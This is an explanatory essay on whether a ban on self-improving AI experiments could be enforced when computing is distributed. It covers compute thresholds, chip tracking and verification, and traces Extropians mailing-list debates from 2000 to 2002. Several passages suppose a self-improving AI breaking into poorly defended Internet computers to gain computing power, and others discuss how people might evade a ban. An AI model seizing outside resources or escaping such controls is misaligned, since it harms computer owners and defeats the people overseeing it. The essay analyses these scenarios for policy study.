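# Can a moratorium on self-improving AI experiments be enforced when computing is distributed?

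## What a moratorium on self-improving AI would have to stop

A moratorium on self-improving AI would be a binding halt, temporary or open-ended, on work in which an AI system helps make itself or its successor more capable. People who propose one fear a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier, until the system gains ability faster than anyone can assess it. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself in 1965, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later vocabulary from there. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, described a "seed AI", a first program that could rewrite itself into a much more capable one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a mathematical design for an agent that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change helps.

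The oldest objection to banning self-improving AI experiments is that they could run on ordinary networked computers that no authority can watch. This objection goes back to an argument on the Extropians mailing list between 2000 and 2002. Its strength depends on what the ban forbids and how much computing hardware the forbidden experiments need.

### Four kinds of experiment

Definitions of self-improvement vary widely in what they cover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says none exists yet. A ban on that alone would not stop anything anyone does now. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) more broadly includes any process in which an AI system helps to modify itself, keeps the modifications and then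 runs on the revised version. Read generously, that covers the daily work of an AI company. At Anthropic, for example, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can also run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, rather than inside one program.

It helps to sort the experiments by what they change, because that largely settles what hardware they need.

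The most demanding form of self-improvement is training a successor model. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. To make a successor, developers start again with a fresh set of parameters, a process they call pre-training. The existing AI can contribute code, designs or training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that many copies of it can divide the research among themselves.

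Developers can also train an existing model further, which they call post-training. In self-improving post-training, the model writes its own exercises or answers, an automatic check grades them, and training on the graded results changes the model's parameters. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers and places 340 in this category. It finds that the method works where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades where a machine can't.

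A moratorium would also have to stop AI agents that improve training code or algorithms. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools and memory, taking actions until it reaches a goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The 52-fold figure doesn't predict the speedup in real training runs, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. For a ban, the important result is a better method written down as text, which anyone who obtains it can use in a later training run.

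Finally, an agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions. Chen and colleagues use the engineers' word "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent: its prompts, tool definitions, stored memories and control code. All of that is editable text, and agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edit it themselves. These changes can accumulate indefinitely without a training run or any change to the model's parameters.

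### The size of a training run

Training an AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which are counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Developers run these operations on specialised chips, and computing capacity is commonly measured in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the capacity of one H100 as 989 trillion operations a second. A person doing one sum a second would need about 31 million years to do that many. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

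A standard rule of thumb gives the size of a run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training procedure works out how to correct it. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

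One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 115 years for this run, while ten thousand would need a little over four days. Real runs take at least twice as long because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nobody trains such a model on a handful of chips, so rule-makers can use a compute threshold, which is a limit, in FLOP or in chips, above which a rule applies.

A cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one task. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draw about 10 megawatts, so each chip uses roughly as much power as a small electric heater. A hundred of these chips fit in a 12-metre container. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate that the largest training runs at the time drew well above 100 megawatts, an amount that would supply about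 80,000 households.

Training depends on the links between chips as much as on the chips themselves. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then passes its corrections to the others. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes this exchange as happening several times a second. Bandwidth and latency limit it. Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. The 40-billion-parameter model above takes up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one full copy takes about 26 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than Internet connections outside data centres, and nearly two hours on a home line of 100 megabits a second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, whatever the bandwidth. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a signal from New York to Tokyo takes at least 55 thousandths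 of a second, during which an H100 can do about 54 trillion operations.

For years these limits kept each large training run inside one building, but they have loosened. Distributed training means training one model on several separate clusters under a single developer's control, while decentralised training uses machines contributed by many independent participants. Both benefit from low-communication training methods, which let distant machines exchange data rarely and in compressed form. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* estimates that Internet bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre. Pluralis works on decentralised training, so it has an incentive to understate this gap. Kryś and colleagues report methods that cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Because that reduction is similar in size to the gap, people now take seriously an objection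 that was speculative in 2000.

### What enforcement has to do

To enforce a halt, an authority has to define the forbidden act, know where the capable machines are, detect violations, and respond to them.

A moratorium must first define what it bans, so that inspectors can tell whether the banned act took place. In their draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by search or learning. This covers training a successor and training an existing model further, but not an agent that only edits its own harness. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also expressly excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change the parameters. Work on better algorithms falls under a separate set of research restrictions. Inspectors don't have to argue about motives, because the draft presumes that unauthorised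 development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task.

Locating the machines means both tracking new chips from the factory and finding undeclared chips that owners already hold. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the tracking feasible because so few firms can make the chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. The agreement's breakdown point is the amount of hidden hardware at which this search fails, and below that amount nobody can reliably enforce the agreement.

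Detecting violations is the core of verification, the process by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work at a known data centre. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors test the register, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This method works only on chips that inspectors know about, so it cannot detect a violation on machines they have not located.

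How to respond to a detected violation is the least studied part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and acknowledge that they leave open what would deter anyone. Anthropic notes that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

### The objection from distributed computing

The strongest version of the objection that the evidence supports is that distributed computing breaks the middle steps of this chain. Physical searches for hidden AI facilities depend on the facilities being large. A satellite can pick out the cooling equipment at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a container with a hundred looks like ordinary commercial premises from the outside. If the same job runs across many small sites, a search has no large facility to find. Detection then fails too, because inspectors can't audit chips they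 haven't found. Where the job is split across rented machines, each cloud company sees only a modest job.

Evasion also gets easier over time, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of computing yields, keeps rising. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a fixed level of capability fall threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a job that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 40. The research behind such gains often requires little computing already. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers produced around half of the innovations in two well-known models on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount he calls "effectively undetectable".

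This is a serious argument, but it combines two largely unrelated ways to evade a moratorium. One is to spread a large job across many sites. Kryś and colleagues stress that this does not reduce the number of chips the job needs; somebody still has to buy 10,000 chips, even if they are split among a hundred containers. Scher and Thiergart conclude that authorities should track chips rather than rely on spotting secret data centres. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI judges decentralised training technically feasible at the scale of the leading models, but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather that much computing this decade. The other way is to do a small job, such as improving an algorithm or a harness. This needs no distributed computing, only a modest cluster in one room, which would be just as hard to find if the Internet did not exist.

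### Three claims in one

People who raise the objection may mean that no ban can be perfect, that no ban can be effective, or that a ban would do harm. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Hardly anyone disputes that any ban would be imperfect. Scher, who works on how to verify such restrictions, knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

Showing that no ban can be effective is much harder, because an objector would have to show that the research that escapes the ban is enough to reach the dangerous result about as soon as open research would have. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level, because most people and nearly all investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and there is no firmer estimate. He adds that ideas that work well in small experiments often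 fail at scale, so testing them properly takes more computing, which is easier to detect.

One premise held by supporters of a ban would make an imperfect ban almost equivalent to an ineffective one. Scher and colleagues observe that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept down the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. They insist that no such failures can be tolerated with superintelligence, because a single breakout anywhere "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Anyone who accepts this has to regard every weakness in the ban as potentially fatal. Even so, a ban that delayed the first breach by twenty years would provide twenty more years to solve the safety problem, which is the purpose of the draft.

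The claim that a ban would do harm is different, because even a ban that worked perfectly would do some harm. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own proposal, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and openings for authoritarian abuse. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a verified pause, worries about partial compliance. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But that harm arises only if the ban holds back careful developers while careless ones carry on, so a critic who makes this argument can't also claim that bans have no effect on anyone.

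## The Extropian dispute over banning self-improving AI, 2000 to 2002

The Extropians were a loose group of technology enthusiasts, centred in California, who expected science to give people very long lives, greater intelligence and eventually minds that could exist without biological bodies. In the 1990s their organisation, Extropy Institute, set up an email list to discuss these prospects. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, its members included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

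The Extropians were an unlikely source for a proposal to ban research. Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that they wanted to "push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible" and to get rid of governments. Still, most of the arguments that people now make about whether an AI moratorium could work appeared on the group's mailing list within about two years, usually in hasty emails written within hours of each other.

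### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

The subject reached the list from outside, through Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included AI, threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a line of research because its results are too dangerous.

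For enforcement, Joy suggested a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, according to The Register (2000), whose reviewer doubted that this was practical.

The magazine was on sale by mid-March, and on 13 March 2000 a member who had not yet read the essay posted about where Extropians would probably disagree with Joy. They feared accidents as much as he did, including "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying nanomachines. But they accepted that humanity might change a great deal, perhaps into something nonbiological, and a few were content for intelligent machines to replace people altogether. So Joy was asking them to give up an outcome that many looked forward to.

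Max More, a philosopher and Extropy Institute's president, wrote the institute's official answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued in part that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and military power, and that no one could force them to. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he reasoned that they could hardly stop every company, state and hidden group from working on AI or nanotechnology. More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero" and thought that a partial version would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else.

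More supports his point about agreement by explaining why people would refuse. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, as Scher and colleagues observe. More also treats three very different technologies as one, and doesn't consider what equipment an AI project would need or whether anyone could detect it.

By June *Wired* had printed about ten pages of letters on the essay. The list member who summarised them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) had expected readers to attack Joy, as the list had, and was disappointed that most of them approved. Two of the letters took a position between a total ban and no ban. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up narrow and especially dangerous techniques, because banning whole fields would drive them underground, where the least responsible people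 would have all the expertise. The novelist Vernor Vinge added that a ban is probably a bad one if its enforcers have to keep using the forbidden technology themselves, a problem that came up again two years later.

### Leitl's first proposal, September 2000

Eugene Leitl (2000), a member of the list, turned relinquishment into rules for AI. On 29 September 2000, in a thread called *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, another poster asked him whether he wanted to forbid roboticists to make robots that were too smart. Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address and later signed himself Eugen, replied with a short regulatory code.

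Leitl wanted to control programs that use evolutionary algorithms to change machine instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a large set of candidate programs, keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats the process many times. The result is a program that nobody designed and perhaps nobody understands. He thought a dangerous AI was most likely to arise this way.

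Laboratories doing such work would have to keep their computers in a secure building with no outside connection. Disks could enter the building but never leave it, and staff would destroy old hard drives on site. Enforcement would get a higher priority as individual installations grew more powerful, an idea similar to the later compute threshold. Governments would also outlaw "AI@home" projects, by which Leitl meant any project that ran evolving code on computers lent by the public. The name plays on SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their home computers to the search for alien radio signals.

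He claimed only that these rules would contain infectious code that escaped from AI research, not that they would contain an AI. They were meant to buy time by reducing the number of places where a disaster could start. He declined to suggest physically splitting up the Internet, because he thought no one could enforce that worldwide and someone would probably misuse it. He also said that he would use a nuclear weapon on anyone about to succeed despite a universal moratorium, and much of the following week's argument was about this remark.

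CYMM (2000), a poster known on the list only by those letters, replied about three and a half hours later, asking how anyone could stop people from writing AI if "you can't stop people from writing klutzy computer viruses". CYMM argued that force might work against a state, but that it had not ended drug production in the Andes and would do even less against some 20,000 young programmers working from student rooms and family homes in many countries. CYMM expected them to hide their programs with encryption and pursue the work with religious fervour.

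This is nearly the modern form of the objection from distributed computing, but CYMM supported it only with comparisons. The comparison with viruses assumes that one person could build self-improving AI on one cheap computer, as one person can write and test a virus. If so, CYMM is right that no police force could keep up, but if the work needs a room full of machines, even a fervent student in a dormitory cannot do it. The drug trade better shows how demand keeps an illegal business alive, but a drug producer has customers from the first harvest, while someone building an illegal AI might work for years with nothing to sell.

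Leitl replied within two hours and raised penalties and detection for the first time. He conceded that "You can't stop them completely", but said severe penalties would deter some people and network monitoring would catch some of the rest. The monitoring would look for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. An infected machine sends odd packets of data to many others, some of which then begin to do the same, and this pattern stands out in the traffic. Once the worm has found a packet that breaks into a given type of computer, it keeps using that packet, so the network can learn to block it. Operators would also divide the network into segments and remotely restore infected machines to a clean state. Leitl expected the worm to adapt to these measures and wanted only to hinder it.

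The Slammer worm, which appeared in January 2003, showed how little time such a system would have to respond. It infected more than 67,000 computers in ten minutes, according to a Bloomberg report by William Selway that a member copied into *The emergence of AI*, a post to a later Extropian list. During the first minute it doubled every 8.5 seconds, while its predecessor Code Red had taken 37 minutes to double. People could not have responded to Slammer in time, so Leitl's filter would have had to work automatically.

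A more basic problem is that this kind of traffic analysis finds software that spreads to computers without their owners' consent. CYMM's students would willingly run their programs on their own machines, leaving no trail of break-ins. In the reply, Leitl discussed a runaway AI that steals computers but hardly discussed the people who might build one.

Samantha Atkins (2000), a programmer, raised a different objection to the proposal the next day. She pointed out that common optimisation techniques already change machine instructions and that many ordinary systems write and run new code while operating. She was planning a tool that would apply a series of standard improvements to source code in an evolutionary manner and keep the better versions. Leitl's rule, as written, would probably have covered her tool, although the tool had no prospect of becoming a dangerous AI. The rule applied to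 a programming technique that harmless programs also used. This was one of the better arguments in the dispute because it required no guess about the future. Atkins also said that "moratoriums do not work", but she gave no reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about seed AI, was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that hoped to build a seed AI. In *Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), he responded mainly to the talk of bombing. He argued that somebody would have to make the decisive choices, and that the engineers who understood the system were better placed to make them than whoever could use force. His argument addressed who should decide, and over the following days the discussion turned to whether a ban could work.

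### Would there be "Turing Police"?

The posters called their imagined enforcers the Turing Police, a name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which an organisation called Turing tries to hold AIs back. Robert Sawyer, another science fiction writer, had mentioned it in his newspaper reply to Joy, which he reposted as *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015).

Brian Atkins (2000), the director of the Singularity Institute, thought the debate was pointless. On 2 October he wrote that there were no Turing Police and that he saw no sign of any developing. In another post that day he predicted superhuman AI within twenty years, and said he expected no police to be chasing all the AIs that "hackers and scientists out there will dream up". James Rogers, another member, agreed about the police and called regulation "a fruitless strategy". He also opposed it on principle, but he wanted developers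 to restrict the computing resources of any AI they built until they had contingency plans.

Hal Finney (2000), a programmer known for his work on encryption, was less sure. He wrote that twenty years might be too short, because computers might stop getting faster, software was improving slowly and AI researchers had often been too optimistic. He also thought that self-improvement could not take off until people had built something smarter than themselves by ordinary means, which would happen slowly and in public view. Companies would sell each improvement as it came, so the public would know roughly how far AI had got. If people were more afraid than hopeful, "we might well see Turing Police enforcing restrictions on AI research".

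Brian Atkins replied the same evening with two objections. Companies were already selling software they advertised as intelligent, and he thought it extremely unlikely that the American government would outlaw the field once it had become a huge market. He also asked how the government would tell permitted work from forbidden work if the law allowed clever software and banned only the kind that might lead to general intelligence. Would it watch "every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in", when anyone could encrypt their code?

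An hour later Finney said he was "predicting, not recommending", and gave the list's most careful answer to whether a ban could work. He asked whether, if AI research were illegal, anonymous hackers around the world would really build an AI together, hidden by encryption. The nearest thing he knew of was open-source programming, where volunteers write software jointly and publish it. He judged that an AI would be orders of magnitude harder than any such project, with a more distant and less certain reward. He thought only the few people who had made AI the supreme goal of their lives would stay with it. He expected their efforts to be small, uncoordinated and much slower than open research, and unlikely to produce a superhuman AI.

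Finney had no data either, but a critic could dispute each step of his argument with evidence. He also asked how much progress would continue under a ban, while the other posters mostly asked whether any would. A quarter of a century later, Scher used similar reasoning to guess how much a ban would shrink the research effort.

The argument covers only anonymous volunteers, not a government or company that secretly breaks the ban with money and paid staff. It also assumes that the work needs many people, which was a fair assumption in 2000 but is a weaker one now that AI systems write much of the code at an AI company.

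One possible answer to Brian Atkins's question about lines of code is for the authorities to monitor hardware instead, if dangerous experiments need a lot of it. Leitl moved towards this answer in the early hours of 3 October, when he wrote that "Intelligence is not only a software problem". He argued that a mind needs to store a certain number of bits and change them at a certain speed, and that below some threshold even perfect software would not reach human level. He then conceded much of the argument by adding that the networks would still need protection from worms, "since the Net as a whole is certainly adequate".

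He therefore held that a single computer was too small to be dangerous, but that all the connected computers together were big enough. He gave no calculations for either claim. He asked the right question, which was how much hardware the average hacker would own by 2020, but offered no estimate.

In the same post he conceded that the authorities could not contain even most of the dangerous work, and that enforcement would soon do more harm than good and provoke people into rebellion. He also saw no case for regulating AI until it neared the danger level, which he had put two to three decades away, or between about 2020 and 2030. His opponents usually understated these concessions. He said the logic of the debate had pushed him into a position he would not have dreamed of holding before.

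Yudkowsky asked him a few hours later what would count as winning. If nanotechnology, AI and uploading were all illegal, how would the emergency ever end? (Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software.)

### The list of countermeasures, March 2002

Leitl gave a fuller answer in March 2002, when a member, Colin Hales, asked him for a list of protective measures in a thread called *Revolting AI*. Leitl (2002) listed eight, "off the top of my head".

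He began with isolation, as he had in 2000. He proposed that anyone running AI experiments with evolutionary algorithms should use only machines with no network connection, follow a written containment procedure, and wipe the equipment completely before reusing it elsewhere.

He next proposed making the network itself more secure. Programmers should rebuild it on provably secure protocols, and computers should differ more from one another so that one flaw would not expose them all. Hackers should earn bounties for breaking things. Researchers should build an aggressive, constantly changing worm, test it in the laboratory, repair most of the holes it found, and then release it to find the rest. His third measure was the automatic traffic analysis he had described to CYMM, which would now also be able to cut off parts of the network or switch machines off through hardware that no intruder could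 alter.

Two of the measures applied directly to AI research. The first was that developers should make no AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog "until we're good and ready". The second was that someone should track AI researchers, sales of computer clusters and how the buyers used them, though Leitl did not say who.

Leitl's last three proposals were meant to end the emergency. He proposed that governments or firms speed up research on uploading and on self-copying machines for use in space, so that some people could live off the planet. The first uploaded minds would act as regulators while a mass programme moved everyone else who wished to go. Once as many people as possible were much harder to kill, the restrictions could lapse. Leitl added that none of this gave absolute security and that he did not like half of it.

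The list is very uneven as a plan for enforcement. The item on tracking clusters is close to what treaty drafters propose today, but it is one clause long and omits how large a cluster has to be before anyone records the sale, who keeps the records, and what happens to clusters that people already own. The measures for the network are the most detailed, and like the traffic analysis of 2000, they guard against escaped software.

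Dan Clemmensen (2002) replied that morning. He thought the list might help against some catastrophes, but the most important repairs would come too late, because Microsoft would fix its software only if compelled, and compelling it would take several years. Millions of computers with free connections between them were running vulnerable operating systems, so "the resources needed for an AI are available". He also worried about the stronger network defences themselves. An attacker could corrupt a protective worm, which every machine would then accept as safe. A program able to recognise an AI from its behaviour would have to be nearly intelligent already, which is a concrete case of Vinge's difficulty about enforcers who need the forbidden technology.

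Clemmensen then argued that there were far too many computer scientists to monitor, and that a bureaucracy large enough to try would be open to corruption and evasion. Clemmensen thought clusters would be no easier to monitor, since a great many existed and anyone could make another from the machines in a computer laboratory, an office building or a shop, and that an AI probably didn't need a cluster anyway.

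His point about shops and offices was sound in 2002, when a cluster could be built from ordinary office computers and cables, so a record of cluster sales would have missed most of the available capacity. The point is much weaker for large training runs, which depend on specialised chips that few firms can make. His claim about the number of computer scientists assumes that the watchers must follow all of them, though only a small fraction worked on anything relevant. His answer to whether an AI would need a cluster, "probably not", is a guess, but it matters more than anything else in his email because, if it is right, no register of machines can help.

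Samantha Atkins (2002) went through the list line by line. She called isolation "really insufficient" and asked what would stop the testing worm from becoming intelligent itself. She also asked what readiness would look like, and whether everyone would be dead before it came. She argued that uploading might be impossible without help from advanced AI, and that settlements in space would only enlarge the territory somebody had to police. She answered "NO" to tracking researchers and clusters. She thought freedom mattered more than tracking everything "that might be a little scary", and that most progress would stop if researchers needed permission for every new idea.

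These objections are mainly about the harm the ban would do, and they would apply even if it worked perfectly. The claim that progress would stop is a factual prediction, and Leitl answered it with the example of recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms. Governments regulate this research, severely where dangerous human pathogens are involved. "Nevertheless, progress still happens," he said. Such rules would be new to computer science, he added, but they were common in other industries.

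Leitl's comparison is a good answer to that prediction, because it shows that a licensing system can leave room for useful work. It doesn't help with detection, since a field can advance under regulation while a few people secretly break the rules. It is also narrower in scope than what Atkins was objecting to, because Leitl's example was a set of rules for particular experiments, not surveillance of a whole profession.

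He also answered some of her other questions directly. He said the testing worm would only search for weaknesses by brute force and would contain nothing resembling a brain. By closing holes, it would reduce the number of computers that an escaped AI could seize. He thought limiting "the initial size of the petri dish" was worthwhile because an AI needed a minimum amount of computing to get started. He defined readiness as having between a million and a billion uploaded people, preferably not on Earth. Yudkowsky finally had a definition of winning, but it meant that the moratorium would last until someone had invented uploading, a technology at least as speculative as AI.

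### June 2002: "literally impossible"

The argument resumed in June, in a thread titled *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*. Leitl no longer specified evolutionary code and now described the danger as experiments with "positive feedback autoenhancement loops", or runaway self-improvement. He asked for fewer of these experiments, starting with the most dangerous, and for work on making people less vulnerable. AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal seemed safe to him, but he wanted to discourage groups that were aiming for human level.

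Lee Corbin, another member, had said that someone somewhere would do it regardless. Leitl replied that this treated a probability as a certainty and assumed that nobody could intervene, and he thought both assumptions false. He then made his strongest statement about enforcement in the two years: "Given the threshold required, clandestine projects are not likely to succeed while remaining clandestine." In other words, a project large enough to succeed would probably be noticed. That argument depends on the threshold, and Leitl still gave no figure for it.

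Michael Roy Ames (2002) answered on 9 June that Leitl's request was well meant but impractical. Millions of computers around the world could "easily" run such experiments, he wrote, so it was "literally impossible to curtail experimentation in this area". In the rest of his email, he argued that a ban would be wrong even if it were possible, because people need more intelligence to solve their problems, and because bad actors would build AI anyway and good actors would then need it for defence. He equated relinquishment with suicide and ended by saying he would not stop trying.

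Ames's sentence is the clearest statement of the objection from this period, but it has almost no support. There were millions of computers, but he gave no evidence or argument that the experiments could "easily" run on them, which he needed to show. Even if he had shown it, "curtail" means reduce, and a law can reduce an activity that it cannot abolish. Ames himself was writing openly under his own name, so a ban would at least have forced him to decide whether to carry on in secret.

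An hour before Ames, Yudkowsky (2002) had attacked the same proposal more thoroughly. Leitl had called enforcing a ban a separate issue, to be dealt with in due time. Yudkowsky replied that it was "the crux of the entire issue", because there is no point in choosing a ban over safer AI if the ban cannot happen. When Leitl wrote of influencing how fast a self-improving AI took off, Yudkowsky asked what would cause that: "Act of Congress? Waving magic wand?" He asked for a concrete scenario repeatedly in one email. He also argued that an attempt to slow things down would slow the most careful researchers first.

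His best point about feasibility was that Leitl's exit plan required uploading millions of people, which would take an immense amount of computing power. He asked how the world could have that much while nobody managed to build an AI with the computers "lying around in the basement", and whether a world government would control every machine and outlaw networks. He added that even this would not work, but did not say why. Still, the problem he had found was real, because Leitl's moratorium could end only once hardware was abundant, and the growing supply of hardware would make the moratorium harder to enforce every year until then.

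Yudkowsky was right that Leitl needed to propose a mechanism for the ban. But Leitl's failure to give one in a few emails is weak evidence that none exists, and he never claimed to be an expert on regulation. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins also worked for an institute whose plans a ban would have ended. The institute took the same position in its published guidelines, predicting that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Bill Hibbard quoted that passage in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) and called the neglect of politics a fundamental error.

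### The missing number

Leitl and Ames contradicted each other about how much computing a self-improving AI would need, but neither gave a figure. Leitl thought it would need a lot. The easiest route he could see was to let programs compete like predators and prey on "a sea of molecular hardware", which did not exist, or to take over a large part of the Internet. Yudkowsky thought that hardware in a basement might be enough, and Clemmensen doubted that anyone would need a cluster. Ames's reference to millions of computers could mean either that each machine was enough by itself or that they would be enough together, a difference that matters enormously for enforcement.

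If the Internet of 2000 connected a hundred million computers, each doing a billion operations a second, together they would have had about the capacity of a hundred H100 chips, a single container's worth. These are round figures, meant only to indicate scale. The training run for DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have taken all of them some fifteen months running continuously, and would have taken one of them more than 120 million years.

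If a dangerous AI takes roughly as much training as a leading model of 2025, Leitl was right that a lone hacker in 2000 had no chance, and about right that the whole Net was adequate. Nobody knows whether it does. Nobody in 2000 had the methods behind DeepSeek-R1, and with worse methods the same result would have needed far more computing. A much smaller experiment, such as testing a new algorithm, might have fitted on one desk, and Ames's claim holds for experiments of that size.

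The fifteen months also depend on the assumption, which favours the objectors, that a hundred million computers on home and office connections could work together as if they were in one room. Most posters who cited the size of the Net did not address this assumption, although list members had argued in 2001 about whether an AI could run over such slow links at all.

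## The 2001 dispute over running an AI across the Internet

Between 25 May and 2 June 2001, members of the Extropians list argued about whether millions of scattered machines would add up to one capable machine. They were debating how quickly an AI would improve once built, and whether it could speed itself up by spreading to other people's computers, rather than debating a ban.

### Were there enough computers?

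Many members expected a "Singularity", a time when machine intelligence would overtake people and change the world faster than anyone could follow. Some thought AI would reach human level and stay there for decades, but Yudkowsky thought it would become superintelligent soon after passing some threshold. Spike Jones, another member, asked him whether a seed AI built that year would have enough hardware to become superintelligent.

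Yudkowsky answered, without giving figures, that the Internet already held enough computing power. He said an AI could break into much of it and use it because it was "poorly defended", a phrase he took from Leitl among others.

Robert Bradbury (2001), who doubted the claim, supplied some on 27 May. He assumed that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that the Internet consisted of 10¹⁰ machines performing 10⁹ operations a second each:

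10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁹ operations a second

10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 1/1,000

To match one brain, an AI would therefore need one machine in a thousand to be both reachable and vulnerable. Bradbury doubted it could find that many, because most machines were behind firewalls, which block unwanted connections from outside. He had put several of his own machines behind firewalls after a bad experience, and he thought most companies were more careful than he was.

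His count of ten billion computers was far too high, at more than one for every person alive. A regular survey of the Internet found 109,574,429 hosts in January 2001, according to results posted by Olafsson (2001), and 125,888,197 in July, according to the table *Internet growth*. These figures are rough because the survey counted named Internet addresses. A named address does not prove that a machine exists, according to ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey*, and the survey also missed machines without one. But even including those offline, only 530 million personal computers were in use in 2000 and 603 million in 2001, according to ClickZ's *PC Market Headed for Geographic Shift*.

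The correction strengthens Bradbury's case. With about 120 million hosts, an AI would have had to capture one in twelve, rather than one in a thousand, to match a single brain. Even if it could have reached every personal computer in the world, it would have needed one in fifty or sixty. The weakest figure is the estimate of 10¹⁶ for a brain, which nobody had measured. If the true number were a hundred times lower, one host in 1,200 would have been enough.

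Bradbury also argued that matching the computing power of one human brain would not lead to rapid self-improvement, since people have that much and still don't know how to redesign themselves. An AI that evolved by trial and error would need spare capacity to make many altered copies of itself and discard the failures. On the corrected figures, all the hosts on the Internet together had the computing power of about twelve brains, which leaves little room for such copies.

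People breaking a ban wouldn't need to seize computers if the owners lent them willingly, as SETI@home's volunteers did. That project averaged 71 trillion operations a second in September 2001, according to distributedcomputing.info's *Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects*, while the fastest single computer reached 12.3 trillion. So pooling home computers worked for at least some jobs. But even the largest pool had less than 1% of the capacity that Bradbury attributed to a brain, and it had recruited its members in public, which an illegal project could hardly do.

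### Why adding machines can slow a system down

Later on 27 May, Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, attacked Bradbury and Yudkowsky's shared assumption that the capacity of separate machines could simply be added up. He was baffled that so many knowledgeable people accepted this. He wrote that slow links with long delays were unsuitable for a very large share of algorithms and for "essentially *every* plausible AI architecture". Most programs would run more slowly if spread over the Internet.

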